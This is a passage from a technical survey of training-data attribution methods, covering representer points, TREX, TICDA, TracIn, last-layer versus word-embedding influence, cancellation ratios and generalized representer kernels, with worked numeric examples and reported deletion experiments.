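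Yolcu and colleagues also checked the heatmaps by editing a handwritten 2. Three of its five most influential training images shared its upper arc. Erasing the arc reduced the values of those three by about 67 per cent and the values of the other two by 51 per cent. Erasing the base instead reduced them by 60 and 70 per cent respectively. So the heatmaps indicate which parts of the test image the similarity depends on, at least for this digit, but the differences are modest and the experiment involved no retraining.

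In their gorilla study, Nolting and colleagues found that the feature vectors of their photographs all pointed in similar directions. The heatmaps on a test image therefore looked nearly the same whichever training image they belonged to, so agreement between ten of them should not be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### A probe for the sex of gorillas

The gorilla network has no logit for "male" or "female". It turns each photograph into a vector and identifies an animal by finding the most similar vectors, so Nolting and colleagues had to explain linear probes instead, including a support vector machine. On gorillas that neither the network nor the probe had seen, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a random male photograph above a random female one 91 per cent of the time.

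Blackbacks, the maturing males, were four times as common among the support vectors as in the training set. The hinge loss should produce this, because unmistakable silverbacks and adult females fall outside the margin on the correct side and get no weight.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used what the probe had found, Nolting and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations midway through the network and let the remaining layers run. They excluded photographs of the same animal from the search. At a moderate strength, 24 per cent of the photographs that had matched another gorilla of the same sex now matched one of the opposite sex. Random directions did this less than 4 per cent of the time. The network evidently uses something close to the probe's direction, but this doesn't establish which photographs it learned the direction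 from.

### Tree ensembles

An ensemble of decision trees has no last layer to refit with an L2 penalty. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, get around this with a surrogate. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosted trees add up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total decides the class. TREX keeps the trees fixed and turns an input's route through them into a feature vector, in one of three ways:

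| Features | Entries |
|---|---|
| LeafPath | one per leaf: 1 if the input reaches the leaf, otherwise 0 |
| TreeOutput | one per tree: the number in the leaf the input reaches |
| LeafOutput | one per leaf: the leaf's number if the input reaches it, otherwise 0 |

The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors. Suppose two inputs reach the same leaf in one tree, where the leaf value is 5, and different leaves in another, where the values are 3.8 and −1. Their similarity is 1 under LeafPath, 25 under LeafOutput, and 25 − 3.8 = 21.2 under TreeOutput, which also includes the product of the two values from the second tree.

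TREX then uses this kernel to fit a logistic regression or a support vector machine to the classes that the ensemble predicts, not the true labels. It solves the dual problem, so each training example gets a weight, and the support vector machine again makes most weights zero. In tests on four datasets, including one with almost 300,000 census records, Brophy and Lowd report that TREX found noisy training examples better than the previous best method and ran orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives. In their retraining tests, it was also better at identifying the examples that matter most for accuracy.

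They choose the penalty strength by the Pearson correlation between the surrogate's and the ensemble's predictions on a tenth of the training data. A high correlation is unsurprising with LeafOutput features, which already contain what the trees learned, so a weight of 1 on every entry reproduces the ensemble's score exactly. The surrogate can therefore match the ensemble closely even if its weights αᵢ don't reflect how the training examples shaped the trees.

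### In-context examples

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. To predict a missing entry in a new table, it takes the labelled rows and the incomplete row as input and makes a prediction without changing any parameters. The labelled rows serve as training data, but they don't act through a gradient with respect to the parameters. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, create such a gradient with a surrogate model. They take the hidden representation mᵢ of each labelled row and fit a ridge regression, which is a linear model with squared loss and an L2 penalty, to the labels.

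By the representer theorem, row i would contribute rᵢⱼ mᵢᵀm_q/λ to the probe's score for class j on a new row q, where rᵢ is the row's list of residuals and the penalty is (λ/2)‖B‖² on the probe's coefficients B. TICDA doesn't use this formula. It applies the influence function for the loss:

s = (m_qᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ)(r_qᵀ rᵢ), with H = Σₖ mₖmₖᵀ + λI

A positive score means that giving row i more weight would reduce the probe's loss on row q. Unlike a representer value, the score requires the correct label of q. If q is row i itself, the score is the row's leverage times its squared residual. Benihaddadene and colleagues use this self-influence to look for wrong labels.

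Benihaddadene and colleagues tested TICDA on 38 datasets, with up to 4,096 labelled rows each, after corrupting 20 per cent of the labels. For two different foundation models, a corrupted row had a higher self-influence than a clean one 88 and 89 per cent of the time. The calculation took under three seconds. One model's scores can also be used to clean the data for another. When they discarded the half of the rows that scored worst with TabICLv2, the balanced accuracy of TabPFN-3 rose from 59.0 to 64.4 per cent, whereas discarding half at random lowered it to 56.6 per cent. But if one model's scores work for another, they may reflect the quality of the rows more than how either model uses them.

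### Agreement between surrogate and network

Yolcu and colleagues measured how closely their surrogates match the original network using the cosine between the last-layer weights, the average cosine between the logits, and a correlation between the predicted classes. All three were high for both DualXDA and representer points, and mostly highest for DualXDA at C = 0.001.

These measures can miss important differences. A cosine ignores scale, so a surrogate whose logits are half as large still gets a perfect score. Predicted classes can agree on most images even if the surrogate reproduces none of the network's errors. If the network is right on 95 per cent of the images and the surrogate matches it only on those, they agree 95 per cent of the time. This is a particular risk for DualXDA because it fits the labels and may correct the network's mistakes. Counting shared errors separately, as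 Engel and colleagues do, would reveal the difference.

Even perfect agreement between the surrogate's predictions and the network's wouldn't show that both models depend on the same training examples. Suppose somebody trains a network without 100 of the available images and then fits the surrogate on all the images, including those 100. Some of the 100 may well become support vectors, and the explanation would then attribute predictions to images the network was never trained on.

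Something similar may have happened with the gorillas. A probe on the stock network, which had not yet been trained to recognise gorillas, separated the sexes about as well as one on the finished network. The photographs in the probe's list therefore explain the probe, but much of the network's ability to tell the sexes apart probably came from its earlier training. Many different sets of photographs also produce similar probes. Changing the strength of the penalty changed which photographs made up the probe, but moved the AUROC by only 0.008 on average in the later layers. Probes fitted with a single photograph per gorilla also performed well.

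The formula for scoring examples also matters. DETAIL, an earlier method for language models, fits the same ridge regression as TICDA but includes the whole penalty in each example's loss, so it estimates the effect of removing an example and the penalty together. The two surrogates make identical predictions, but DETAIL's scores did badly in the tests by Benihaddadene and colleagues.

A direct test of the surrogate is to remove examples from the original model's data and compare the result with the surrogate's prediction. For a tabular foundation model, this takes one run per row and no retraining. Benihaddadene and colleagues did this for every row and found that the measured effects had rank correlations with TICDA's self-influence of 0.79 for one model and 0.67 for the other. This is evidence that the probe and the model depend on similar rows, though the corrupted labels may account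 for much of the correlation. Two rankings that put the corrupted 20 per cent first and were otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.48. When the scores measured the effect on other rows instead of self-influence, the correlation for the second model was only 0.33.

Part of the remaining gap may come from holding the representations fixed. Removing a row changes how the model represents all the others, by about 3 per cent with 512 rows and 0.5 per cent with 4,096. Benihaddadene and colleagues consider this small enough to ignore in large tables. But a single row's effect on the probe also shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rows, so the effect they omit may remain just as important relative to the one they measure. Refitting the probe on the new representations after each removal would separate the two effects. They define this quantity but report only how far the representations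 move.

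## What attribution restricted to the last layer leaves out

Representer points and the surrogates fitted on a network's features treat those features as fixed, so they leave out how training examples shape them. Most of a network's parameters lie below the last layer. In a ResNet-50 with 50 classes, the last layer has about 100,000 of some 24 million weights.

### Two ways to change a logit

Write a single logit as Φ(x) = wᵀf(x), where the features f(x) depend on the parameters θ of all the lower layers. If training example i gets a little more weight, training moves w by some amount Δw and θ by some amount Δθ. To first order, the logit changes by

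ΔΦ(x) ≈ Δwᵀf(x) + wᵀJ(x)Δθ

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to θ. The last-layer term, Δwᵀf(x), is the effect of changing the last layer while the features stay fixed. The feature term, wᵀJ(x)Δθ, is the effect of changing the features while the last layer stays fixed.

Both terms are easy to write out for one gradient step of size η on example i. If the example's residual is rᵢ, the step gives Δw = ηrᵢ f(xᵢ) and Δθ = ηrᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀw, so

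ΔΦ(x) ≈ ηrᵢ [ f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) + wᵀJ(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀw ]

Representer points use the product f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x) as their measure of similarity. Last-layer methods leave out the other product, which measures whether the two inputs would change the lower layers' weights in the same direction. Tsai and colleagues compare the two kinds of similarity in controlled tests and describe the last-layer version as treating the network as a linear machine on top of a learned feature map.

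An influence function restricted to the last layer also leaves out the feature term. It gets the last-layer term slightly wrong as well, because its Hessian treats the features as fixed while w moves to its new optimum. In the full calculation, w and θ adjust to each other.

### A two-layer example

The omitted term can be much larger than the one that remains. For example, a linear network might have output aᵀVx, where V is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.1, and a = (1, 1). If the training input and the test input are both (0, 1), both have the feature vector Vx = (0, 0.1), so the last-layer similarity is 0.01. The first layer adds ‖a‖² xᵀx′ = 2, which makes the total 2.01.

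The network's output is 0.1, so if the example's target is 1, its residual is 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the last-layer term predicts a rise of 0.0009 in the output, and the full formula predicts a rise of 0.181. The actual rise is 0.182.

Leaving out the feature term can also reverse a ranking. For the test input (0.1, 1), two training inputs have the following similarities:

| Training input | Last layer | Added by the first layer | Total |
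|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.01 |
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

If the training examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal residuals, attribution restricted to the last layer ranks (1, 0) far above (0, 1), although a training step on (0, 1) would change the output almost seven times as much as a step on (1, 0).

These numbers depend on the relative scale of the two layers' weights. Multiplying V by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but for the original pair of inputs the last-layer similarity becomes 1 and the first layer adds only 0.02. The change in these numbers reflects a real difference, because the two versions learn differently under gradient descent. But since their predictions are identical, you can't tell from a network's predictions how much a last-layer method misses.

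### Examples that act through the features

Suppose we train the original two-layer network on its one example, in very small steps, until the output reaches 1. This moves a to about (1.08, 1.12) and the second column of V from (0, 0.1) to about (0.40, 0.51). Nearly all the learning has happened in the first layer, since the old a with the new V would give an output of 0.91, while the new a with the old V would give 0.11.

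The residual is now zero, so both terms of the formula for a gradient step vanish, even though the output would still be 0.1 without this example. Including the lower layers therefore doesn't help if the calculation uses only the end of training. It also has to cover the period when the residual was not yet zero, as TracIn does with saved checkpoints.

Representer points can also understate how much a training example contributed to the features the network learned, because each example's weight depends on its residual after the refit. If a photograph helped the network learn to detect stripes, but the network now classifies it correctly with complete confidence, the photograph will get almost no credit when the network recognises another zebra.

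A training example can determine a prediction even when the last layer is fitted without it. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports an experiment with networks that had memorised randomly assigned wrong labels. The researchers reset individual layers and retrained them on only the correctly labelled examples, keeping the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave the mislabelled examples their wrong labels almost 100 per cent of the time.

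If someone refitted such a last layer on only the clean examples, with an L2 penalty, and then decomposed the logit of the wrong label, the contributions of the clean examples would add up to exactly that logit. The mislabelled example that caused the prediction would not appear in the sum.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested whether retraining only the last layer could replace retraining the whole network, which takes more computation. It trained linear models on fixed features from a ResNet-50 that had been trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An example's memorisation score is how much more likely the model is to label it correctly when it is in the training set. Only 38 examples scored above 0.25, although the last layer has more than 200,000 weights and could have memorised many more. The paper concludes that most of the memorisation is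 already in the features. Some influence passes through the last layer, since the linear models still produced 457 pairs of examples in which one strongly influenced the prediction for the other.

Pretraining data are the most extreme case. In the antelope study, the decomposition assigns the whole logit to the animal photographs and none of it to the pretraining images, however much those images shaped how the network represents an antelope. If the pretraining data caused the twelve errors, a list of representer points cannot reveal it.

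### The cancellation effect

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that last-layer scores suffer from a cancellation effect, in which different training examples get large scores that offset one another. Two of the paper's authors had also developed the original method, published four years earlier.

Suppose 1,000 training examples each push a weight up by 1 and 999 push it down by 1. The weight moves by only 1, but all 1,999 examples get scores as large as if they had moved it by themselves. To measure this, Yeh and colleagues define the cancellation ratio of a set of weights W as

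C(W) = Σ_c η_c Σᵢ ‖∇_W L(xᵢ)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖

where c runs over saved checkpoints and η_c is the learning rate. The numerator adds up how hard the examples push, and the denominator adds up how far the weights move. In the example with 1,999 pushes, the ratio is 1,999.

Features that many examples share produce a high ratio of total updates to net change in the weights. The gradient of the last layer is a residual times a feature, so if a feature is active for nearly every input, nearly every example updates the same weights, in a direction that depends on its label. Biases are the extreme case because they act like a feature that always equals 1. In a small convolutional network that sorted news articles into four topics, the total size of the updates to the 102 biases was 12 per cent larger than for the other 21,120 parameters, excluding word embeddings, but the biases moved only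 about a sixth as far. Leaving the biases out of TracIn nearly doubled the effect of deleting the examples it ranked most helpful and quadrupled the effect of deleting those it ranked most harmful.

Yeh and colleagues then computed TracIn scores from one layer of the network at a time and ran a case deletion test with each set of scores. The last two columns show the change in the prediction for the correct class, which should be negative when helpful examples are deleted and positive when harmful ones are.

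| Layer | Cosine between gradients of different examples | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples deleted | Harmful examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The layers with less cancellation did better in the deletion test. Using only the first layer worked about as well as using all of them, while deleting the examples identified as harmful from the last layer alone made the predictions worse. But the test covered only one network with four layers, whose cancellation ratios differ by less than a factor of two, so many other differences between early and late layers could explain the results.

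It is also hard to say how much cancellation is too much. At a stationary point without a penalty, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero in every layer, so they cancel completely. With an L2 penalty on the last layer, the gradients in that layer sum to −2λnW, so the smaller λ is, the closer they come to cancelling. Large opposing terms are therefore a normal result of the representer point formula, as in the three-point model.

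### Moving to the word embeddings

The first layer of a language model is a table with one vector, or embedding, for each word or word fragment. A training sentence produces a gradient only for the embeddings of the words it contains. The inner product of two sentences' gradients therefore reduces to a sum over the words they share:

Σ_w ∇_w L(xᵢ)ᵀ∇_w L(x), over all words w in both sentences

This lets the calculation run with little compute even for a table as large as BERT's, which has 23 million entries. It also shows which words link a training sentence to a test sentence.

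The score depends on context and not only on word counts, because each gradient passes back through all the higher layers. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with sentence pairs in which the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. For two pairs that both used "not" to express dislike, "not" contributed 0.34 to the score. Its contribution was −0.12 for a pair with a different label and −0.05 for a pair that contained "not only". Sentences with no words in common can still get a score through the special tokens that mark the start and end of every input.

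In the main deletion test, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models to detect toxic comments, sort news articles, and solve MNLI, an inference task. They repeated the toxicity test with RoBERTa. The table lists the average change in the prediction from deleting helpful examples, followed by the change from deleting harmful ones. For toxic comments and news, they deleted 10 to 100 of 50,000 training examples and retrained ten times for each setting. The scores in the "word overlap" column use the loss derivatives from last-layer TracIn but replace the feature similarity with TF-IDF, a standard measure of how many distinctive words two texts share.

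| Task and model | Representer points | Influence functions, last layer | TracIn, last layer | Word overlap | TracIn, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.008 / 0.021 | −0.008 / 0.014 | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.100 / 0.149 |
| News, BERT | −0.016 / 0.028 | −0.018 / 0.033 | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.090 / 0.072 | −0.166 / 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | – | – | 0.006 / 0.026 | −0.004 / 0.005 | −0.198 / 0.169 |
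| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | −0.004 / 0.012 | −0.011 / 0.023 | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.001 / 0.006 | −0.030 / 0.033 |

With BERT, the word embeddings beat all the last-layer methods by a wide margin. The MNLI figures are for a version that keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each sentence. The RoBERTa result is much weaker. Its standard deviations are around 0.02, so the lead over last-layer influence functions could be due to chance.

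Another experiment used 40 comments that the toxicity model had misclassified. Deleting the 50 training examples ranked most harmful by the word embeddings and retraining the model corrected a mistake 73 per cent of the time, while average accuracy fell by only 0.01 per cent. With last-layer influence functions, the figure was 33 per cent, barely above the 30 per cent achieved by retraining without deleting anything.

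The word-embedding method also has trouble when the training and test comments share few words. When Yeh and colleagues restricted the search to the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment, no method found examples whose deletion had the expected effect. The word embeddings did better than the last layer only after the researchers froze the embeddings during training, and even then the effects were small (−0.018 and 0.026).

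### Whether cancellation is the cause

The deletion results show that last-layer attribution did badly on these tasks, but not that cancellation was the reason. Another possible reason, which Yeh and colleagues give in an appendix, is that the last layer discards too much information to measure how similar two sentences are. Replacing last-layer similarity with word overlap, while keeping the loss derivatives the same, improved the results several times over on toxic comments and news with BERT. It didn't help on MNLI, where a single "not" can reverse the label.

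Large residuals may also be a cause. Of the 100 training comments that last-layer TracIn ranked highest, an average of 49 were also among the 100 with the largest loss derivatives, and only 22 were among the 100 with the most similar features. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments. Sui and colleagues found the same fault in representer points, and neural collapse would make it worse.

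Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the cancellation account directly. They used RoBERTa-large and three newer language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight language tasks, with 20 per cent of training labels flipped. For each group of layers, they computed influence scores, averaged them over a validation set, deleted the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of training examples, and retrained. If cancellation makes scores unreliable, filtering with scores from layers with higher cancellation ratios should have produced less accurate models.

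The cancellation ratio showed little relation to accuracy. The correlation between them lay between −0.4 and 0.3 for every model and method, and many of the values were close to zero. The word embeddings had the lowest average ratios. But in Llama-3.2 1B, the classification head, which is the last layer, had a ratio of 3.1, almost as low as the embeddings' 2.9, and it ranked last. The first group of attention layers had the highest ratio, 8.4, and ranked first or second. The results for this model are weak evidence, however, because no set of averaged scores did better on it than deleting examples at random.

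Vitel and Chhabra also prove that including weights with high cancellation can make it easier to tell a mislabelled example from a clean one. For instance, if two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, those gradients cancel, but a test input with a gradient of 1 still separates the examples by giving them scores of 1 and −1. The proof shows only that such test inputs exist, and Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that for other inputs the same weights make the separation worse.

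The experiments confirm that the last layer does badly when scores are averaged. On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10 to 15 per cent higher than the worst, which was usually the head. The best layers were generally in the first half of the larger models and towards the end of RoBERTa-large.

However, much of the head's disadvantage on two of the models came from averaging. Vitel and Chhabra tried a voting scheme in which each validation example votes for the training examples it ranks lowest, so that a few very large scores can't dominate. On Mistral 7B, voting moved TracIn on the head from twelfth place to first. On one task, SST-2, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 90.3 per cent, compared with 80.8 per cent for random deletion. On RoBERTa-large, the head moved from tenth place to second, but on Llama it stayed near the bottom. So the last layer can contain useful information about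 mislabelled data that averaging hides. However, voting over many validation examples doesn't help explain a single prediction.

The reply doesn't overturn the 2022 deletion results, because it tests how well scores help clean up a dataset, not whether they find the examples behind one prediction. Vitel and Chhabra also kept the word embeddings frozen during training, which may have put the embedding layer at a disadvantage, and they computed the cancellation ratio at a single checkpoint, whereas Yeh and colleagues summed it over training. Still, the ratio is no longer a sound basis for choosing a layer. The last layer did perform poorly in the deletion test, but crude similarities and large residuals explain that at least as well as cancellation does.

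### Which layers to use in language models

Studies from 2026 also differ on which layer is best. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) used gradients from every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B to select training data, then fine-tuned the model on each selection. It found a stable region of suitable layers in the middle of the network, where gradients were strong and changed little when the same content was reworded.

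*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) instead argues for using the last layer. On ordinary web text, the gradient was by far the largest in the output layer, while each internal layer contributed only a few per cent. The paper warns that a large gradient doesn't guarantee useful results, since finding relevant examples depends on how similar their gradients are. However, the cosines between different examples' gradients varied less in the middle layers and more again near the end, which suggests that gradients in the last layer can be used to distinguish examples. Using only this layer also avoids backpropagating through the whole network for every example.

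These results don't necessarily contradict those of Yeh and colleagues, who say that their findings may not hold for models that generate text. A toxicity classifier has only two classes, so its last layer receives very little information about each comment. The last layer of a language model has a row for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and receives a residual for each token at every position in the text, so two passages are much less likely than two comments to produce the same pattern of residuals by chance.

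Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to explain a general behaviour, such as malicious advice, rather than a single output. They represent the behaviour by a direction v in the activations of a chosen layer. Without the Hessian, the influence of a training example on v is, up to its sign,

vᵀJ(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ∇L(xᵢ)

where J now contains the derivatives of that layer's activations with respect to the parameters and ∇L(xᵢ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. This has the same form as the feature term of a logit. To save time, Kowal and colleagues replace J(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves out how the parameters link the two inputs. The test input then drops out of the formula, so every input gets the same ranking.

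That would be useless for explaining one prediction, but it suits a search for data that cause a general behaviour. Two simplified methods of this kind scored 1,000 examples in 57 and 142 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. In many of the experiments, the simplified methods found harmful fine-tuning data about as well as influence functions did. Kowal and colleagues also warn that influence scores for a single test example tend to be higher for training examples with similar wording. This could be especially problematic for a method based on word embeddings, which depends on shared words by design.

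### When only the last layer was trained

If the lower layers are frozen and the listed examples trained only a new linear head, the restriction to the last layer leaves out nothing about those examples, because Δθ is zero and the feature term disappears. In the two-layer example with V frozen, a step on the training example barely changes the output, so the similarity of 0.01 is correct. Yeh and colleagues explicitly exclude the frozen-layer case from their criticism.

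Suppose a hospital takes a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, freezes it, and trains a linear head on 5,000 X-rays. If the head has an L2 penalty and training reaches the minimum, the representer theorem applies to the model the hospital uses, without refitting the head or training a student model. The hospital can quickly check the ranking by deleting the highest-ranked X-rays and retraining the head. Because the problem has a single minimum, random starting values don't affect the result. An X-ray's share of a prediction is still different from the effect of removing it, and X-rays with large residuals still tend to dominate the ranking.

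The list still leaves out the pretraining photographs, but this matters only for some questions. The hospital can use the list to decide which of its X-rays to check for wrong labels, since all the candidates are on it. But if the frozen features can't distinguish a fracture from a fold in the skin, the listed X-rays aren't the cause, and correcting their labels won't fix the problem.

In many networks, fine-tuning changes the lower layers only a little. To estimate how much a last-layer method would miss, one can fit a new head to the features from before fine-tuning and compare its predictions with those of the fine-tuned network. If they agree closely, including on the errors, the training examples the method lists probably had most of their effect through the last layer. If they don't, the changes in the features matter, and the similarity measure has to include the lower layers.

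## Kernels that cover all layers

Representer point selection compares two inputs only by their last-layer features, but other similarity measures use every layer. Tsai and colleagues group many such methods into one family, the generalized representers. In each, the value of training example i for a test input x is αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where the weight αᵢ doesn't depend on x and K is a kernel. They derived this form from a set of axioms, then tested which weights and kernels best predict the effect of deleting training examples.

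### Six axioms

Write v(i → x) for the value an explanation gives to training example i when it explains one logit of input x. Tsai and colleagues propose six requirements:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values of all training examples add up to the logit. |
| Self-explanation | If an example has a value of zero for itself, it has a value of zero for every input. |
| Symmetric zero | If two examples have nonzero values for themselves and one has a value of zero for the other, the reverse value is zero too. |
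| Symmetric cycle | Going round any closed chain of examples, the product of the values is the same in both directions. |
| Continuity | Values change continuously with the test input. |
| Irreducibility | For any set of examples, the matrix of their values for one another has a determinant of at least zero. |

They prove that an explanation satisfies the five axioms other than efficiency if and only if v(i → x) = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) for some real weights αᵢ and continuous positive-definite kernel K.

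The symmetric cycle axiom does most of the work. For three examples it requires

v(1 → 2) v(2 → 3) v(3 → 1) = v(1 → 3) v(3 → 2) v(2 → 1)

A weight times a symmetric similarity always satisfies the axiom, because both sides contain the same three weights and the same three similarities. The proof shows the converse. It gives one example a weight of 1 and finds the weight of any other example by multiplying ratios of the form v(i → j)/v(j → i) along a chain between the two. The axiom guarantees that every chain gives the same weight. Dividing the values by the weights leaves a symmetric similarity, and the last two axioms are included to make it a kernel.

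Efficiency is a natural requirement if the values are meant as shares of the prediction, but not if they are meant as the effects of removing training examples, which don't add up to the prediction. Self-explanation resembles the dummy axiom of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Under that axiom, a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that continuity and irreducibility mainly serve to produce a kernel.

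The cycle axiom is harder to defend because it excludes at least one sensible method, though Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law. Suppose TracIn uses two checkpoints with a learning rate of 1. At the early checkpoint, examples A, B and C all have residuals of 1 and similarities of 1. At the late checkpoint, only A has a nonzero residual and only A and B have a nonzero similarity, both still 1. TracIn then gives A a value of 2 for B, and every other value between two different examples is 1. Multiplying the values from A to B to C and back to A gives 2, but multiplying them in the other direction gives 1. It is hard to see what is wrong with these values, which violate the axiom only because the network's similarities changed during training.

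### Negative weights and the choice of kernel

Another problem with the theorem is that it allows any real weights, while irreducibility applied to a single example requires v(i → i) ≥ 0, so no example may count against its own logit. The original representer points violate this requirement whenever an example has a negative weight. In the model with three training points, for instance, the third example has a value of −0.68 for itself.

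The other direction fails too. Let the inputs be single numbers, and let v(x → z) be −|x||z| when x is negative and z is positive, and |x||z| otherwise. This satisfies all five axioms. But v(1 → 1), v(−1 → −1) and v(1 → −1) are all 1, while v(−1 → 1) is −1, and no weight times a kernel can produce these four values.

The theorem's idea also works for negative weights, but its statement needs a simple repair. For every example with a negative value for itself, we reverse the sign of all its values. We then apply irreducibility to the result and add the condition that two examples never have values of opposite sign for each other.

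A larger limitation is that the axioms don't determine which kernel to use. The constant kernel K = 1 satisfies the five axioms and produces the same list for every test input. Also requiring efficiency rules out kernels that can't express the network's function, but it still allows the product of two inputs' logits, which gives each training example a fixed percentage of every prediction. Choosing a kernel therefore requires something beyond the axioms, such as knowledge of the model or a deletion test.

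### Three ways to find the weights

Once we have a kernel, the most direct way to find weights is to project the network onto the kernel's function space. This means fitting a function h from that space to the network's logits Φ by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), Φ(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖h‖²

By the representer theorem, h is exactly equal to a weighted sum of kernel functions, with weights −(1/λn) ∂L/∂h(xᵢ). Tsai and colleagues call these weights the surrogate derivative. The method is the same as the student and teacher method of Yeh and colleagues, but with a free choice of kernel.

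A second option is the target derivative, the negative derivative of the training loss at the network's own output, −∂L(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)/∂Φ(xᵢ). It needs no refit, but the sum of the terms no longer equals any particular quantity. Tsai and colleagues justify it as an approximation because h is close to Φ and, in a well-trained network, Φ is close to the label. This makes both kinds of weight small but not necessarily similar, since the target derivative measures the network's error against the label and the surrogate derivative measures the surrogate's error against the network. For example, if the label is 1, the network's output is 0.90 and the surrogate's output is 0.91, then under the squared loss the target derivative is 0.10 and the surrogate derivative is −0.01 before scaling.

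The third option, tracking, sums the loss derivatives over all of training, each multiplied by its step size. For example, suppose a model has one weight that starts at zero, and one training example with feature 1 and target 1. With the loss ½(y − Φ)² and a step size of 0.5, the residuals at the first three steps are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The tracking weight is 0.5 · (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.875, which equals the model's output after those steps. The target derivative is the remaining residual, 0.125, which approaches zero as training continues, even though the tracking weight for the learned example stays large.

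If the kernel stays fixed, the tracked terms add up to the change in the model's output over training. In a deep network, the kernel changes during training. In their experiments, Tsai and colleagues recorded the derivatives throughout training but multiplied them by a kernel from a single moment, so the terms no longer add up exactly to the change in output. Tracking also requires access to the training run, so it can't be used on a network downloaded after training.

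### From last-layer features to the neural tangent kernel

Tsai and colleagues compare three kernels. The inner product of last-layer features, combined with the surrogate derivative, is RPS-L2. The neural tangent kernel instead uses the gradient of the logit with respect to all parameters, g(x) = ∇Φ(x):

K(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′)

This kernel is a sum of one term per layer, and the last layer's term is the ordinary feature similarity. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) notes that the term for any fully connected layer is the product of two similarities, one between the activations entering the layer and one between the gradients of the logit with respect to the layer's outputs. Two images therefore count as similar in a layer only if they produce similar activations entering it and changes in its outputs would affect the logit in similar ways.

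The influence kernel puts the inverse Hessian between the gradients, g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x′). It is positive semi-definite at a strict minimum or with enough damping. The influence function for a logit is then a generalized representer with the target derivative rᵢ as its weight:

(1/n) rᵢ · g(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹g(x)

TracIn for a logit uses the neural tangent kernel Kₜ and the residual at each checkpoint t, along with the learning rate ηₜ:

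Σₜ ηₜ rᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ · Kₜ(xᵢ, x)

Each checkpoint contributes a generalized representer, but their sum generally isn't one, as the example with A, B and C shows. Tsai and colleagues describe the sum as an extension of the framework to several kernels.

With several classes, a training picture's residual for "zebra" affects only the zebra logit under the last-layer kernel. The neural tangent kernel becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each class. Its off-diagonal entries measure how a residual for "zebra" affects other logits, such as the one for "antelope", by changing the lower layers.

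The two-layer network from the previous section shows how much the kernel matters. Its only training example raised the output by 0.90, from 0.1 to 1. With very small training steps, the tracking weight is 0.391.

| Kernel | Similarity of the example to itself | Value with the tracking weight |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, after training | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Neural tangent kernel, before training | 2.01 | 0.79 |
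| Neural tangent kernel, after training | 2.83 | 1.11 |

The last-layer kernel misses most of the example's effect. The neural tangent kernel gets much closer, but it underestimates the effect when computed before training and overestimates it when computed after training.

The exact sum is also harder to interpret with the neural tangent kernel. To compute the surrogate derivative, Tsai and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters θ and refit the parameters to some θ′ with an L2 penalty. The values then add up to g(x)ᵀθ′, where g(x) is the gradient of the logit at θ, and not to the logit itself. In a ReLU network with three layers and no biases, g(x)ᵀθ is three times the logit, because each layer's weights, multiplied by their gradients and summed, give the logit. If the refit stays close to θ, the values add up to about three times the logit.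 The factor of three doesn't affect the ranking, but a user who reads the values as shares of the prediction should divide them by three.

### The deletion experiments

Tsai and colleagues tested their combinations on small convolutional networks with three layers, each of which distinguishes two classes:

| Dataset | Task | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten 1s and 5s | about 95,000 | 97.9% |
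| CIFAR-10 | aeroplanes and cars | about 95,000 | 92.4% |
| Toxicity | toxic and other comments | 1,602,257 | 80.4% |
| AGnews | world and sports news | 1,602,257 | 92.8% |

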